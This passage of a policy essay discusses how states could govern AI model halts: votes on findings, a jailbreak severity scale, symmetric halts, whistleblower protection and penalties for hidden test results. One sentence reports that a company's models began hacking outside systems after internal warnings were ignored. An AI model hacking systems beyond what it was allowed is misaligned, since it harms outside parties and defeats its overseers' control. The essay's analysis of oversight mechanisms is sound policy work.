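Separate votes on the facts and on the halt make it harder for a government to disguise an economic objection as a technical one. But State B's representatives can still vote dishonestly on whether the model completed 31 projects, knowing that the vote on the halt comes next. That is another reason to leave the finding to evaluators and let governments vote only on the response.

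Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the Commerce Department could have ended the speculation in June by publicly explaining the threat, the steps needed to remove it and whether other models had similar flaws. However, a full explanation of a jailbreak would also show people how to use it.

A government could publish a score for a jailbreak without revealing how to perform it. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are drafting a scale that rates a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, the June jailbreak would have scored low on at least the first. But the companies drafting the scale would benefit if it rated most jailbreaks as minor, so someone else should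 set the level that requires action.

A halt that applies to all parties removes much of the reward for a false accusation. Besides Amazon, at least five other companies called officials about Fable before the order. If those reports could also have taken the callers' own models offline, the companies would have had a reason to check the evidence carefully. But the same halt can hurt some parties more than others. Suppose a two-month halt costs State A's companies $1 billion and State B's leading company $4 billion. State A's government might accept that loss to slow its rival, so a halt that applies to everyone still needs a penalty for deliberately false reports.

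### Making honesty pay

Whistleblowers can raise the chance of detection more cheaply than inspectors can. Suppose 30 employees know that their company has hidden a result, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5%, the combined chance rises to about 79%. In reality, colleagues influence one another, so the chance might be much lower at a company with a strong culture of secrecy.

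Employees often know about problems early. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But the draft federal bill would protect only employees who report a violation of federal law. Bullock points out that legal development can also be dangerous. He prefers a separate bill that would protect disclosures to the government about any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, safety or national security. Neither bill would help an employee in a country that treats such a disclosure as betraying state secrets.

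The last safeguard is to impose no penalty for an honest report beyond the time lost in the halt. If this halved the loss from reporting, a developer would gain $2.5 billion by hiding the result instead of $5 billion. Protected whistleblowers, together with inspectors who have an independent 30% chance of finding out, would detect about 85% of concealment. The penalty needed to deter concealment would then fall from $16.7 billion to about $2.9 billion.

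Companies might treat such a promise as an amnesty, keeping quiet for months and confessing when they hear that inspectors are coming. A and B could protect only reports made within a few days of the test, and exclude any harm the model has already done. A company could still avoid the deadline by never running the test, so the agreement would have to require testing and punish a missed test as severely as a hidden result.
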